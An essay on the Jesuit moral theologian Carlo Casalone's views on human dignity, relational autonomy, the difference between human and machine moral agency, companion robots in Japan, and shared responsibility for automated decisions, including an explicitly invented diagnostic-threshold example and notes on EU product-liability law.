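# Carlo Casalone SJ on theological anthropology, human dignity and artificial intelligence

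## Casalone's work and the view of the human person behind it

Carlo Casalone is an Italian Jesuit, physician and moral theologian who has spent most of his career on medical ethics. A small part of his work, most of it from 2020 and 2021, deals with artificial intelligence. That part rests on theological anthropology, the branch of theology that studies what a human being is, in relation to God, others and the world. Its main idea is human dignity, the worth every person has, which in Catholic teaching does not depend on abilities or usefulness. Casalone mostly argues about dignity in connection with patients, old people and the dying, and his views on machines have to be understood through those arguments.

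COREP's *Curriculum vitae* for Casalone, dated 6 February 2023, lists a medical degree from the University of Milan in 1981 and a post as a research physician at the city's Sacco hospital in 1982. His earliest publications are physiology papers on how the heart and its nerves react when the blood supply fails. Between 1986 and 1997 he studied philosophy in Naples, then theology in Brussels and Rome, where he took his doctorate at the Jesuit-run Pontifical Gregorian University. He wrote for and helped edit the Jesuit review *Aggiornamenti Sociali* from 1996 to 2008. From 2008 to 2015 he represented the head of the Jesuit order at *La Civiltà Cattolica*, the journal that later published his main article on AI. He also sat on the ethics committee of Milan's national cancer institute and, between 2019 and 2021, on the jury of an Italian conference on robot-assisted rehabilitation.

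In February 2023, Casalone still held five of the roles listed in his curriculum vitae. He had been president of the Fondazione Carlo Maria Martini since 2013, a member of the Pontifical Academy for Life since 2017 and a visiting lecturer at the Gregorian since 2018. He also belonged to an international forum of Catholic bioethicists and sat on the scientific committee of a foundation named after Don Carlo Gnocchi. The Martini foundation looks after the writings of Cardinal Martini, archbishop of Milan from 1979 to 2002. The Academy is the Vatican body that John Paul II founded in 1994 to study ethical questions about human life, and Casalone has worked in its scientific section. *Moraaltheoloog Carlo Casalone*, an undated interview with the Belgian Catholic outlet Otheo, also connects him with the Martini foundation, the Academy and the Gregorian. It describes the Academy's 2024 end-of-life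 lexicon as recent, so he still held those three posts at about that time. Neither document shows whether he holds them in late 2026.

### The texts on AI, and whose views they contain

The Pontifical Gregorian University's *Principali pubblicazioni*, a list of Casalone's writings up to early 2025, has some ninety entries. More than a dozen concern end-of-life decisions, and three are plainly about AI. He wrote only one of those three alone, *Una ricerca etica condivisa nell'era digitale* ("Shared ethical research in the digital age"), a fourteen-page article in *La Civiltà Cattolica* in April 2020. The following month, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a short comment on what the Catholic Church can contribute to digital ethics, by Edoardo Sinibaldi as first author, Casalone and several others, including Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Academy. *Human-Centric AI*,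 a policy brief for the G20 governments, followed in September 2021. Casalone is listed first among its six authors, who include the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Francesca Rossi of IBM Research.

The few other known items are only loosely related to the subject. Casalone published an essay on sustainability and "ethics by design" in the magazine *Vita e Pensiero* in 2024. A 2019 article on human community has a passage on new technologies, and two of the answers in the Otheo interview are about AI. Pope Leo XIV released an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026) gives its length as roughly 42,000 words. No comment on the encyclical by Casalone is known.

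Much of this small record is not Casalone's alone, so it needs careful handling. The first half of the April 2020 article explains a speech by Pope Francis, *Incontro con i partecipanti alla plenaria della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2020). Paglia read it for the pope on 28 February 2020, the day the Academy presented the Rome Call, a voluntary text on AI ethics. Casalone marks the pope's sentences as quotations, so readers can usually tell whose words they are reading. One quotation differs from the Vatican's published text, in which Francis warns that critical thinking goes numb when a few people know everything about the rest of us and we know nothing about them. Casalone's version has "demobilisation" instead of numbing. He may have worked from an earlier draft.

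Paglia's *Tecnologie digitali ed etica* (2021) repeats passages of Casalone's article almost word for word. Both articles contain a sentence about computers making new interventions on human heredity possible while computing research borrows from neuroscience, and the only real difference is that Paglia writes "genetic" where Casalone has "hereditary". Their descriptions of the Rome Call also match for long stretches. All three men call, in nearly the same words, for intermediate bodies, associations between the individual and the state, to represent users' ethical concerns. Paglia's notes cite Casalone's 2019 article but not the one from 2020. Casalone published first, but he may not have originated the shared passages, since both men worked for the Academy and may have drawn on a common draft.

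It is safest to attribute to Casalone only the views he signs or states himself, and in the 2020 article he is often endorsing an idea of the pope's. The interview is the most personal source, but Otheo printed it in Dutch, a language his curriculum vitae does not list, so the exact wording is probably a translator's.

### A life received from others

Casalone gave his fullest account of the person before he wrote about AI, in a commentary for *La Civiltà Cattolica* on Pope Francis's letter *Humana communitas* (2019). The letter marked the Academy's twenty-fifth anniversary in January 2019. The commentary's English title is *'Humana Communitas': Human life in the drama of relationships* (2020). The Italian title's word, *trama* (weave), describes the contents better than "drama".

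Casalone begins by splitting the word *communitas*, as the philosopher Roberto Esposito does, into *cum*, "together", and *munus*, a gift that brings a duty. A community is then a group of people who have received the same gift and take responsibility for it. For a Christian, the gift is life itself, which comes from God's love, so nobody begins as a self-sufficient individual who later chooses to form relationships.

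He supports this with an observation about birth that a non-believer could share. In the womb, the mother's body meets the child's needs at once, but a newborn survives only by expressing its needs and finding someone who responds. Need directs people towards one another, much as thirst directs them to water. Casalone adopts the moral conclusion Francis draws in the letter, that there is a reasonable connection between the care each person received at the start of life and the care that person gives to others.

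This step will trouble readers who do not share the theology. Everyone once depended on somebody, but a duty to care for strangers does not follow without a further premise, perhaps about gratitude or fairness. In Casalone's account, the idea of gift is that premise. He also concedes that people do not always receive adequate care as children, and the article leaves open what someone who received very little owes.

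The commentary, again following Francis, warns against treating human life as a purely biological notion, cut off from experience and history. The pope's 2020 address draws the same contrast with two terms that are hard to translate, *vita vivente* ("living life") and *vita vissuta* ("lived life"). Living life is the biological side, such as heartbeat and metabolism, which a doctor can measure. Lived life is the biographical side: what has happened to someone and what that person has made of it. A cardiogram shows the state of a patient's heart, but not that the patient's brother died in surgery, which may be why the patient refuses an operation. Francis holds that the two sides belong together and that calculations of functional performance and affordable cost must not override their connection. Casalone quotes this in the 2020 article and concludes that scholars should build bridges between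 the experimental sciences and the humanities.

Speaking for himself, Casalone applies this idea to old age. He told Otheo that old people risk seeing themselves as a burden once they no longer count as productive in market terms, but that the value of a life goes far beyond what a person can do. On this account, losing abilities cannot reduce a person's dignity. He added that old people show most clearly a mutual dependence that is always there and that people like to forget.

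### Dignity, freedom and relational autonomy

Casalone teaches a course on euthanasia and assisted suicide at the Gregorian. In the interview he observes that supporters and opponents of euthanasia both invoke human dignity, so appealing to it does not settle much on its own. In his view they differ about freedom. For some people, dignity consists in being able to exercise one's autonomy, and they understand freedom as self-determination, "as if my life were not influenced by others". Casalone objects that this takes little or no account of relationships.

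He proposes instead relational autonomy, the view that people always exercise their freedom among others, whose lives their choices affect. He gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A person who wears a face mask protects their own health and also slows the spread of the virus, which benefits everybody.

Casalone then argues that if legislators ignore relationships, the weakest people run the greater risk. Someone who is frail and easily influenced may feel pressured, even compelled, to ask for an earlier death to avoid burdening others. A law meant to increase freedom can therefore leave the most vulnerable with less of it. Casalone connects this with what the Dutch text calls *normconsequentialisme*, apparently rule consequentialism, the view that a rule should be judged by what happens when people in general live under it. He therefore asks how a permissive law affects everyone under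 it, including people who would never have asked for it.

The mask is a weaker example than it looks. It shows that choices affect other people, which defenders of self-determination have accepted at least since John Stuart Mill, who held that society may restrict liberty to prevent harm to others. Someone can agree with Mill, wear the mask, and still think that a dying patient's request is primarily the patient's own affair.

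The argument about pressure is better because here the influence runs the other way, from a person's surroundings to their choice. A request made from fear of being a burden is not obviously free, even by the standard of self-determination, so the argument can persuade people who reject Casalone's theology. But it needs evidence of how often people ask to die for this reason where the law allows it, and of how well safeguards such as a second doctor's opinion detect such requests. In the interview, Casalone gives no figures and does not discuss patients who want to die but are not under pressure, whom a prohibition would also bind.

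All this concerns the end of life. When Otheo asked how AI changes human beings, Casalone raised a different worry, that the technology may erode trust. Applying relational autonomy to AI is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one. Suppose a hospital introduces an automated service as an option. Most patients accept it, the human alternative becomes scarce, and those with the least money or confidence end up "choosing" the machine because little else remains. Paglia asked a similar question in 2021: will patients be able to choose a human nurse even if that is less efficient, or will the health system offer them only robots? Casalone's 2020 article has no counterpart to that passage.

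Of the texts Casalone signed, the G20 brief comes closest to the argument that more choice for some can mean less for the weak. In it, he and his colleagues say that trust in AI depends on its promoting people's autonomy while respecting "their fundamental vulnerability", but they go on to their recommendations without making that argument.

### The infosphere

In the 2020 article, Casalone does discuss how digital technology changes the way people see themselves, drawing on Floridi. "Infosphere" is Floridi's word for the whole environment of information in which people now live. In Casalone's summary, an organism operates on information, is connected to others like it, and shares its surroundings with other informational agents, both natural and artificial. In such a setting, it no longer makes sense to ask whether someone is online or offline. Casalone repeats another coinage for this,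 "onlife", and adds that devices also interact with one another, often unnoticed.

Casalone offers this as a description of how people have come to understand themselves, and does not say that a human being is only an informational organism. Paglia goes further in the parallel passage, where he adopts Floridi's term "inforg" (informational organism) and describes the artificial agents as processing information in a "logical and autonomous" way. Casalone omits that phrase, which is consistent with his reserving autonomy in the moral sense for human beings.

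The idea of the infosphere partly fits Casalone's view, since it also puts relations ahead of isolated things. But in the 2019 commentary a relationship begins with a gift and makes the receiver responsible for it, while devices on a network exchange data without any obligation to each other. If relationship meant only connection, a server with many connections would have a stronger claim to dignity than a newborn child. Casalone therefore needs to explain what people do in their relationships that machines do not, and in the 2020 article he looks for the answer in conscience and moral action.

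## The difference between human and machine intelligence

In February 2019, a year before Casalone's article on AI, Francis (2019) told the Pontifical Academy for Life that people were too quick to credit "so-called 'intelligent machines'" with human capacities. He called for a better understanding of what intelligence, conscience and "autonomy of moral action" mean when the subject is a machine. Casalone's own treatment fills two paragraphs of the April 2020 article in *La Civiltà Cattolica*. It concerns moral agency, the capacity to act freely, knowingly and for reasons, and so to be responsible for what one does. Written out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

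1. Moral action expresses decisions that someone has reached knowingly and freely, and for which that person is responsible.
2. Human beings have a conscience and free will. Because they can reflect critically, they can question the criteria and principles by which they decide.
3. They can form relationships of reciprocity, in which each recognises the other as conscious and free.
4. Machines can interact with other things, but their behaviour comes from outside programming, even when nobody can fully predict the results.
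5. Autonomy in the moral sense requires self-awareness and self-knowledge, which allow a person to decide responsibly on the basis of reasons and values.

Casalone concludes that moral intention and moral autonomy belong, strictly speaking, only to human beings.

Casalone concedes that people can judge a machine's behaviour by the values it realises or neglects, so a braking system that spares pedestrians does good without intending to. He also concedes that people can call a machine autonomous, provided they remember that the word applies only by analogy, much as a meal is called "healthy" in a different sense from a person.

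### Where the premises come from

Casalone draws most of this from two earlier documents cited in his footnotes, and his wording is close to theirs. The premises about questioning and programming match *Robotisation of Life* (2019), a paper from COMECE, the commission of Catholic bishops' conferences in the European Union. The paper describes a person as able "to question the criteria and principles upon which to make decisions", whereas a machine "only acts according to its original programming by a human person". The account of autonomy follows the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a panel that advises the European Commission. The statement defines autonomy as the capacity to make laws for oneself and reserves it for humans.

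Casalone added emotional processes to the cognitive ones that the European panel had listed, as well as the remark about unpredictable results. The bishops wrote that a robot cannot question its criteria "at least in its present phase of development", but Casalone makes the claim without that qualification.

The bishops also treat both people and robots as creatures, since God makes people and people make robots. Casalone does not repeat this comparison, which exposes a weak point in the argument. If both are made by another, that origin cannot be what separates them. It is even harder for Casalone to argue otherwise, because his 2019 commentary presents every human life as received from others. Children get their language, habits and first ideas of right and wrong from people they did not choose, yet we still hold them responsible as adults.

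So the premise that machines are programmed from outside proves little by itself. The argument also needs the claim that a machine cannot question what others put into it, whereas a person raised in a strict creed can examine the creed and leave it. The argument then depends mostly on the ability to question one's own criteria.

### Calculating, selecting and deleting

Casalone summarizes the difference by writing that machines calculate more than they think and make selections more than decisions. He defines none of these terms, and "more than" is a weaker claim than saying that machines do not think or decide at all.

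Allocating a hospital's one free bed illustrates what Casalone probably means. A program can rank the patients by their chance of survival and so select one by a given criterion. The doctor who gives that patient the bed makes a decision and has to live with it. She may also ask whether chance of survival is the right criterion, or whether a mother of three small children should come first.

Later papal texts make the same distinction with different verbs. In his speech to the G7 summit, published by the Vatican (2024), Francis spoke freely of "the choices of machines" but warned against taking away people's ability to make decisions about their own lives. In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It quotes Francis's explanation that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical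 inference, whereas human beings can also decide "in their hearts". Casalone did not write the note, which is official teaching, but its position on this point matches his.

Earlier in the 2020 article, Casalone also contrasts forgetting with deleting. He says human memory moves constantly between remembering and forgetting, while machines keep everything people put into them until someone erases it. He takes the idea from the historian Milad Doueihi and thinks it affects both who we are and what a society remembers. Two friends who quarrelled ten years ago may now recall the quarrel only vaguely, and with less anger. If they quarrelled by text message, either every word is still there or one of them has deleted the messages, and neither is much like forgetting.

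This describes an archive well, but a language model rather badly. Training leaves traces of the texts across billions of numerical settings, rather than storing them as files that someone could delete one at a time. Some passages survive word for word, but most do not, and later training can wear away what earlier training put in. This still differs from human forgetting, which happens in the life of someone to whom the past matters. But the simple contrast between a memory that fades and a store that keeps everything no longer holds for language models.

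### Behaviour and the body

The eight-author comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, published on 11 May 2020, approaches the subject through embodiment, agency and intelligence. According to the summary in the Salesian Pontifical University's *Contributions from the Catholic Church to ethical reflections in the digital era*, it distinguishes artificial intelligence, machine intelligence and machine behaviour, and proposes extending the conversation technologists have begun with social scientists to philosophers and theologians. "Machine behaviour" is the study of AI systems from the outside, by observing what they do, roughly as zoologists observe animals.

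It is hard to tell how much of the comment reflects Casalone's own thinking. Our Sunday Visitor's *Papal academy fosters ethics, multidisciplinary alliances in AI debate* quotes the comment's description of an attitude to technology that is "fundamentally confident and welcoming of innovation", but the same phrase appears in the bishops' paper from the year before.

The Vatican note of 2025 criticises the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The note warns that anyone who studies only behaviour may come to treat it as all there is to intelligence. The test requires only that a system produce suitable responses, however it produces them, and so leaves out abstraction, emotion, creativity, and moral and religious sense. In a human being, by contrast, intelligence belongs to the whole person.

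The note then goes well beyond Casalone's two paragraphs. It describes human intelligence as embodied, because it grows through years of sensation, feeling and physical development, and as relational, because people learn with and through one another and are made for communion with others and with God. For example, a person can learn from an illness, from an embrace after a quarrel, or from a sunset, and no device that works only with data has experiences like these. Casalone's argument rests on reflection and freedom, so it could in principle apply to an angel, whereas the note's argument applies only to beings with bodies.

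The note's weak spot is its statement that AI lacks a physical body. That is true of a chatbot, but a robot has sensors and motors. *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, published in February 2026, points out that a robot of modest intelligence can still touch, obstruct or restrain someone, which changes the ethical questions. The note therefore has to mean a living body, one that can fall ill and be comforted. On that reading the difference between humans and machines holds, but it is now a difference in kind of life rather than in problem-solving.

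### Trained models and mathematical proof

Casalone wrote in early 2020, before chatbots built on large language models were in general use, but even then the phrase "outside programming" had to be used with care. The European panel he cites had observed two years earlier that humans no longer programmed such systems "in a linear manner". Its examples included AlphaZero, a program that went from knowing no chess to world-champion strength in four hours. Anthropic goes further in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), explaining that it does not program its Claude models directly. They learn their own strategies during training, and their developers do not understand most of what the models do. Speaking at the Vatican in May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah (2026) contrasted such systems with bridges and aeroplanes, which engineers understand because they designed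 every part.

Casalone's remark about unpredictable results only partly covers this. He seems to have in mind rules that somebody wrote and that have surprising consequences, but nobody wrote the rules of a trained model. The Vatican note falls back on the point that people still set the goals and the training process, even when they cannot reconstruct the path a system takes. That is correct, and it keeps "outside" in the premise. But it also makes the premise look more like a description of upbringing, which does not rule anything out, as with the child.

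Mathematics is a good test of the contrast between calculating and thinking. The Vatican note acknowledges that AI systems can propose solutions their programmers did not foresee. Suppose a model proves a theorem that specialists have tried to prove for decades. Its proof uses a construction none of them had thought of, and they check every step and find it sound.

If thinking means finding an idea that experts had missed, this model has been thinking. A footnote in the Spanish text of the 2025 note, from the Vatican (2025) press office, limits machines to "computational logic" and describes human thought as creative. On that definition of thinking, the contrast is hard to defend as a statement about ability. Calling the proof a very long calculation would not help, because "calculation" would then include the best work in the field, and the contrast would no longer identify anything machines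 cannot do.

Such a proof would barely affect the moral premises. It would not show that the model was aware of anything, cared whether the theorem was true, or could answer for a mistake. Even the premise about questioning one's criteria would still hold, though it needs to be more precise. Finding what other mathematicians have missed is different from asking whether one's own aims are good. Chatbots will also criticise their own instructions when asked, often well, so Casalone needs to specify criticism that binds the critic. That requires conscience, the capacity to judge what is good and be bound by that judgement, and skill at proofs is not evidence for or against it.

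### The functionalist reply

In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its connections with other mental states. Pain, on this view, is whatever state registers damage, distracts attention and makes the creature avoid the cause. The material is irrelevant, so silicon might serve as well as nerve cells.

A functionalist can accept nearly every item on Casalone's list and then ask what each consists in. Suppose a system keeps track of its own reasoning, weighs reasons against one another, changes its principles when it meets a better argument, and sticks to the new ones even when that puts it at a disadvantage. It would be doing everything people do when they follow their conscience. Casalone grounds autonomy in underlying "cognitive and emotional processes". A machine could have these processes if they are identified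 by what they do. Otherwise, Casalone has to say what identifies them and how he detects it in other people, whose minds he knows only through what they say and do.

*Macchine coscienti*, an article in Casalone's journal La Civiltà Cattolica that does not appear to be by him, tells a story about this difficulty. A monk envies the happiness of a fish. His companion asks how he can know that the fish is happy, since he is not a fish. The monk asks in return how his companion can know that he can't know, since his companion is not him. The article nevertheless maintains that machines can never be self-conscious, even in principle.

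A decent answer to the functionalist, at least for now, is that we credit other people with minds partly because they resemble us in body, origin and history, while a language model resembles us mainly in its words. It learned those words from people describing their inner lives, so it would describe an inner life convincingly whether or not it had one. The same caution applies to Olah's suggestion at the Vatican, reported in The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, that AI models show signs of introspection. If a model can report accurately on its own internal states, it has a kind of self-monitoring, which somewhat weakens the premise about self-knowledge. That would not settle whether the model is aware of anything, and Olah's company has an interest in how people answer that question.

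This supports a modest version of Casalone's conclusion, that nobody today has good grounds for treating a machine as a full moral agent. It doesn't support the claim that no machine could ever be one, so the bishops' phrase about the present phase of development was worth keeping.

The disagreement is also partly about words. Luciano Floridi, from whom Casalone borrowed the idea of the infosphere, and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial system can count as a moral agent if it is a source of good or harm, even if it has no mind and bears no responsibility. Casalone already grants that people can judge machine behaviour by its values, but he and Floridi differ over whether to call this agency. Casalone's narrower usage has the advantage that nobody will mistake it for a claim about who is to blame.

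### Infants, dementia and the list of capacities

A newborn cannot question its principles, someone with advanced dementia may no longer be able to, and some people with severe intellectual disabilities never will. If these capacities set human beings above machines, the argument seems to imply that people who lack them rank closer to machines.

The reply is that Casalone's list defines moral agency, not dignity. This fits what he told Otheo about old age. The Vatican note takes the same view of the unborn, the unconscious and old people who are suffering, and it bases dignity on creation in the image of God. On this view, an infant has full dignity but not yet moral agency.

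This works, but one of Casalone's sources does not keep to the distinction. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies reasons that because no artefact is autonomous in the ethical sense, none can have the moral standing of a person or "inherit human dignity". That inference makes dignity depend on autonomy, which would deny dignity to infants too. Casalone rightly borrows the group's account of autonomy without this inference.

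If capacities do not confer dignity, a machine's lack of them cannot be the reason it has no dignity. A believer can say that God made human beings, but not machines, in his image. A reader without that belief needs another reason, such as membership of the human family or the capacity to suffer, and the 2020 article does not give one.

### Conversation robots in Japan

Casalone's most concrete remarks about machines and people concern robots that talk with old people to relieve their loneliness, which he learned of on a working visit to Japan with the Academy. He told Otheo that Christians naturally argue first for more human and physical contact, but that the visit made it clear to him that the robots have an effect and that the old people have "real conversations" with them. He observed that people apparently do not talk only to other people, and gave talking to pets as an example. He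 concluded that the robots may supplement human contact but must not replace it.

The phrase "real conversations" is surprising from someone who makes reciprocity a mark of human relationships. It makes sense if the conversation is real on one side, because the woman who tells a robot about her late husband means what she says and may feel better for saying it. The comparison with pets is less helpful because a dog, unlike the robot, is glad to see her. A dog also doesn't talk, so she is less likely to suppose that it understands what she says about her husband.

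Casalone also compared the robot to the television or tablet that parents put in front of children to keep them quiet while they do something else. The device mainly helps the parent, so a robot in a care home may mainly help the staff. Casalone seems relaxed about this, since technology has always taken over human tasks. The Vatican note is sterner. It denies that any AI can feel empathy, condemns passing a machine off as a person, and warns that those who substitute technology for relationships with God and others embrace a "lifeless image". But it too approves of AI that helps people connect with one another.

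Some philosophers would object to both from the other direction. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* explains that Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel base a robot's moral standing on people's relations with it rather than on its internal nature. On this view, robots may have moral standing if enough people treat them as companions. This seems similar to Casalone's own emphasis on relationships, which is why the reciprocity premise matters to him. Without it, he would have trouble explaining why an old man's attachment to his robot gives the robot no claim on anyone.

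Casalone offers no figures on whether companion machines relieve loneliness, which is an empirical question. A survey would not be enough to answer it. If people with companion robots were lonelier than people without them, the robots might have replaced their friends. But lonely people might also be more likely to get a robot, or something else, such as a bereavement, might explain both the loneliness and the robot.

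A trial in Japanese care homes could give better evidence of cause and effect by assigning robots to some residents at random and comparing those residents with the rest. It would have to count human visits as well as measure loneliness, because a robot that made residents feel less lonely would still fail by Casalone's standard if their families came less often.

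## Responsibility for automated decisions

Casalone's account of responsibility starts from a sentence in the address that Francis wrote for the Academy's meeting of February 2020. In the Italian text, which Casalone quotes, Francis says that a personal act now takes place where a human contribution meets an automatic calculation, so people find it harder to understand the act's object, foresee its effects and define the responsibilities for it. The English version, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Pope Francis, 2020), is weaker because the sentence ends with defining only "the contribution of each factor". Something can contribute to an outcome without being responsible for it, as a faulty thermometer does to a wrong diagnosis.

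The sentence may have originated in the Academy. Vatican News (2020) reported that Paglia mentioned the same three difficulties when he presented the meeting to the press, before he read out the pope's address.

Casalone uses "object" as a technical term from Catholic moral theology without explaining it. Theologians in this tradition judge an act by its object, the intention behind it and its circumstances, which include its consequences. The object is what the person knowingly chooses to do. A nurse who takes morphine from a hospital cupboard may be fetching a patient's dose or stealing. Her movements are the same in both cases, but the object differs. If she steals the drug for a brother in pain, her intention is kind, but the object is still theft.

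Suppose a program ranks patients for extra nursing care and a doctor approves the list. She believes she is helping the sickest, but the program ranks patients by their expected cost, because somebody used cost as a stand-in for illness. On the traditional view, the object of her act is still what she knowingly chose, so the hidden criterion does not make her someone who favours expensive patients. It is harder to say how much she should have found out before approving the list.

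A program's effects are hard to foresee partly because the same setting applies to everyone it handles, including people unlike those its makers tested it on. A doctor's mistaken belief about chest pain harms her own patients, but the same mistake in a program reaches every hospital that buys it. People also adapt to the program, so a doctor who has seen it be right for a year may stop checking it.

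Casalone's 2020 article in La Civiltà Cattolica opens with a case that illustrates the third difficulty, though he does not present it that way. The firm Cambridge Analytica used data from millions of Facebook profiles to influence voters. Two newspapers accused Facebook of making the collection possible and then playing it down or hiding it. Facebook replied that Cambridge Analytica had taken the data illicitly. That may have been true, but it left open what Facebook owed the people whose data it held.

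### Responsibility at each stage

Casalone thinks the existing vocabulary for shared action is inadequate. He mentions "distributed forms of action", "diffuse responsibility" and "multi-agent systems" as approximations but does not propose a better term. His view of moral agency leads him to rule out holding a machine responsible, though people can judge what it does.

Responsibility has to lie with people. Following Francis, Casalone locates it at every stage of a technology, from research, design and production to distribution and individual and collective use. Each stage involves its own responsibilities, and companies share in them. He wants people from several disciplines to examine the foreseeable consequences of each stage, including its effects on relations between humans and machines.

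Collective use is easy to overlook. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash is using it individually. If her health service closes its telephone line and sends everyone to the chatbot, that is a collective use, and the officials who decided on it are accountable for it even if every conversation goes well.

### The systemic approach

Casalone takes the list of stages from Francis and adds a "systemic approach" that has no counterpart in the pope's address. This approach focuses on relations at three levels, and Casalone, a physician, illustrates each with examples from the human body.

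The first level consists of relations within a system. Organs that work together produce qualities that nobody could deduce from studying each organ alone. The second level consists of relations between systems, such as the nervous and hormonal systems, which influence each other. The third level concerns the observer, who decides where a system begins and ends. An anatomist, for example, can assign the blood vessels of the lungs to either the circulatory or the respiratory system.

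Casalone takes from this approach the need for moral judgement that allows for complexity, in a world where people and devices are constantly connected. He does not offer it as a distinct method in ethics, but it has practical uses. Within one clinic, an accurate program and an overworked doctor may together make worse decisions than either would alone. Between clinics, a program that refers more patients for scans lengthens the queue at the hospital that does the scanning.

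The third level matters most for responsibility, although Casalone does not draw this conclusion. Whoever sets the limits of an inquiry also decides who can be found at fault. An investigator who looks only at the doctor and the program will probably blame the doctor, but may reach a different conclusion after also examining the department that bought the program and halved appointment times.

### Users, designers and intermediate bodies

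Casalone says that neither educating end users nor relying on the moral sensitivity of researchers and designers is enough. He gives little argument for this, but the reasons are fairly easy to supply. Even a careful patient who has learned to double-check what a chatbot tells her cannot find out what its makers left out of the training data, or choose a different booking system from the one her hospital has bought. Designers can see and change much more, but they work for a company that wants to sell the product, and they may not know what it is like for a frightened eighty-year-old to use it.

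Francis and Casalone therefore want intermediate bodies to represent the people affected. Francis wants these bodies to speak for educators as well as users. Casalone mentions only users but says they need representation at every stage. For example, a patients' association might see a program's test results before the hospital signs the contract. Casalone does not say what powers such a body should have, and Paglia concedes in his parallel passage that how to achieve these aims remains an open question. Without the right to see documents or delay a purchase, a body could do little except object afterwards.

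Casalone's example is Engineers Without Borders. In its French manifesto, the group asks engineers to take responsibility for the social side of their work and proposes university courses on how technical devices affect social relations, politics and culture. The proposal is sensible but an odd example, because it would improve the moral education of designers, which Casalone has just called insufficient. An association of people with diabetes that negotiates with the makers of insulin pumps would fit his argument better.

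### An invented example: where to set the threshold

The following figures are invented. A program gives each of 1,000 patients a score for a disease and flags everyone whose score is above a threshold. Of the patients, 100 are ill and 900 are healthy.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 75 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 25 |
| Healthy people flagged | 180 | 45 |
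| Healthy people cleared | 720 | 855 |

The higher threshold avoids 135 false alarms but misses 15 more ill people, a ratio of nine to one. Anyone who thinks a missed illness is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the lower threshold. The program cannot calculate which threshold is better, because that depends on how dangerous the disease is, how unpleasant the follow-up test is, and which error patients would rather risk.

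Somebody still chose the threshold. Perhaps an engineer picked the higher one because a larger share of its alarms were correct (75 of 120, against 90 of 270), the company shipped it as the default, and the hospital never changed it. The company would then have passed a moral decision about 15 people to the hospital as a technical setting.

Casalone's stages help sort out who is responsible for what. The researchers are responsible for whether the data resembled real patients, and the designers for making the trade-off visible and adjustable. The company has to publish the error rates, and the distributor should not sell the program for purposes its makers never tested. The hospital is responsible for the threshold it uses, since it knows its patients and how many follow-up tests it can carry out. A doctor who sends home a patient with obvious symptoms is responsible for that decision, even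 if the program did not flag the patient. A patients' association could ask the hospital to defend the nine-to-one ratio in public.

Responsibility can also shift without any change to the program. Suppose the hospital starts using it for routine screening, where only 20 people in 1,000 are ill, and the error rates stay the same. For every 1,000 people screened, the higher threshold now avoids 147 false alarms but misses three more ill people, or 49 false alarms avoided for each additional person missed. The designers' original choice may have been reasonable, but the hospital now needs to choose a threshold for itself.

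### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully foresee or control its behaviour, and we cannot sensibly blame the machine, so nobody may be responsible for some of the harm it causes. The objection is awkward for Casalone because he agrees that machines cannot be responsible and that their results are not fully predictable.

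The threshold example suggests a partial reply. Nobody can say in advance which 25 ill patients the program will miss, but everyone involved can know that it will miss about a quarter of those who are ill. Whoever puts it to use accepts that and is responsible for the result, much as someone who lets a dangerous dog run loose is responsible for the bite without knowing whom it would bite.

The reply gets weaker as systems become more general. If a hospital gives an AI agent access to its records and a list of tasks, it has no error rates to consult, because nobody has counted the ways the agent might go wrong. The hospital can still be held responsible for granting the access, which narrows the responsibility gap. But some of the gap remains, because granting access may seem a small fault compared with the harm that follows.

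An article in the National Catholic Reporter draws on theologians from Aquinas to Ockham, who asked how people could be responsible for their acts if an all-knowing God had designed them. The parallel does not fit Casalone's account of AI, in which the makers know too little and the machine, unlike a person, has no will and so cannot share the blame.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands among public officials. So many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. This problem can arise without learning machines. Church Life Journal's *The Application of Bernard Lonergan's Cognitional Structure in Ethical AI* recounts the arrest of an innocent man after a computer wrongly matched him to a blurry surveillance image. The man asked how to explain to his daughters "that a computer got it wrong, but the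 police listened to it anyway". The software company might say that it supplied only a lead, and the officers might say that they trusted an approved tool.

Casalone's list of stages helps with such a case only if others can identify who is in charge of each stage. Even then, his systemic approach leaves a problem, because if a system can have qualities that none of its parts has alone, it can have such faults too. An inquiry into each stage might find that everyone had done their job and that the service was still dangerous. Someone has to answer for the combination, and Casalone does not say who. In the invented example, the hospital's management is the obvious candidate, because it can look at the program, the patients and the staff together.

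Casalone could add that sharing responsibility need not make each person's share smaller. If two walkers agree to abandon an injured companion, each is fully to blame. He uses the word "co-responsibility" but does not say whether he means it this way.

### EU law in December 2026

European law on compensation already treats shared liability much like the case of the two walkers. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person can claim the full amount from any one of several companies liable for the same damage, and the company that pays can then pursue the others. The claim is not reduced if a third party also contributed to the damage. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect or a causal link is likely,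 the court must presume it unless the company proves otherwise.

The directive explicitly includes software, but it covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it applies to software.

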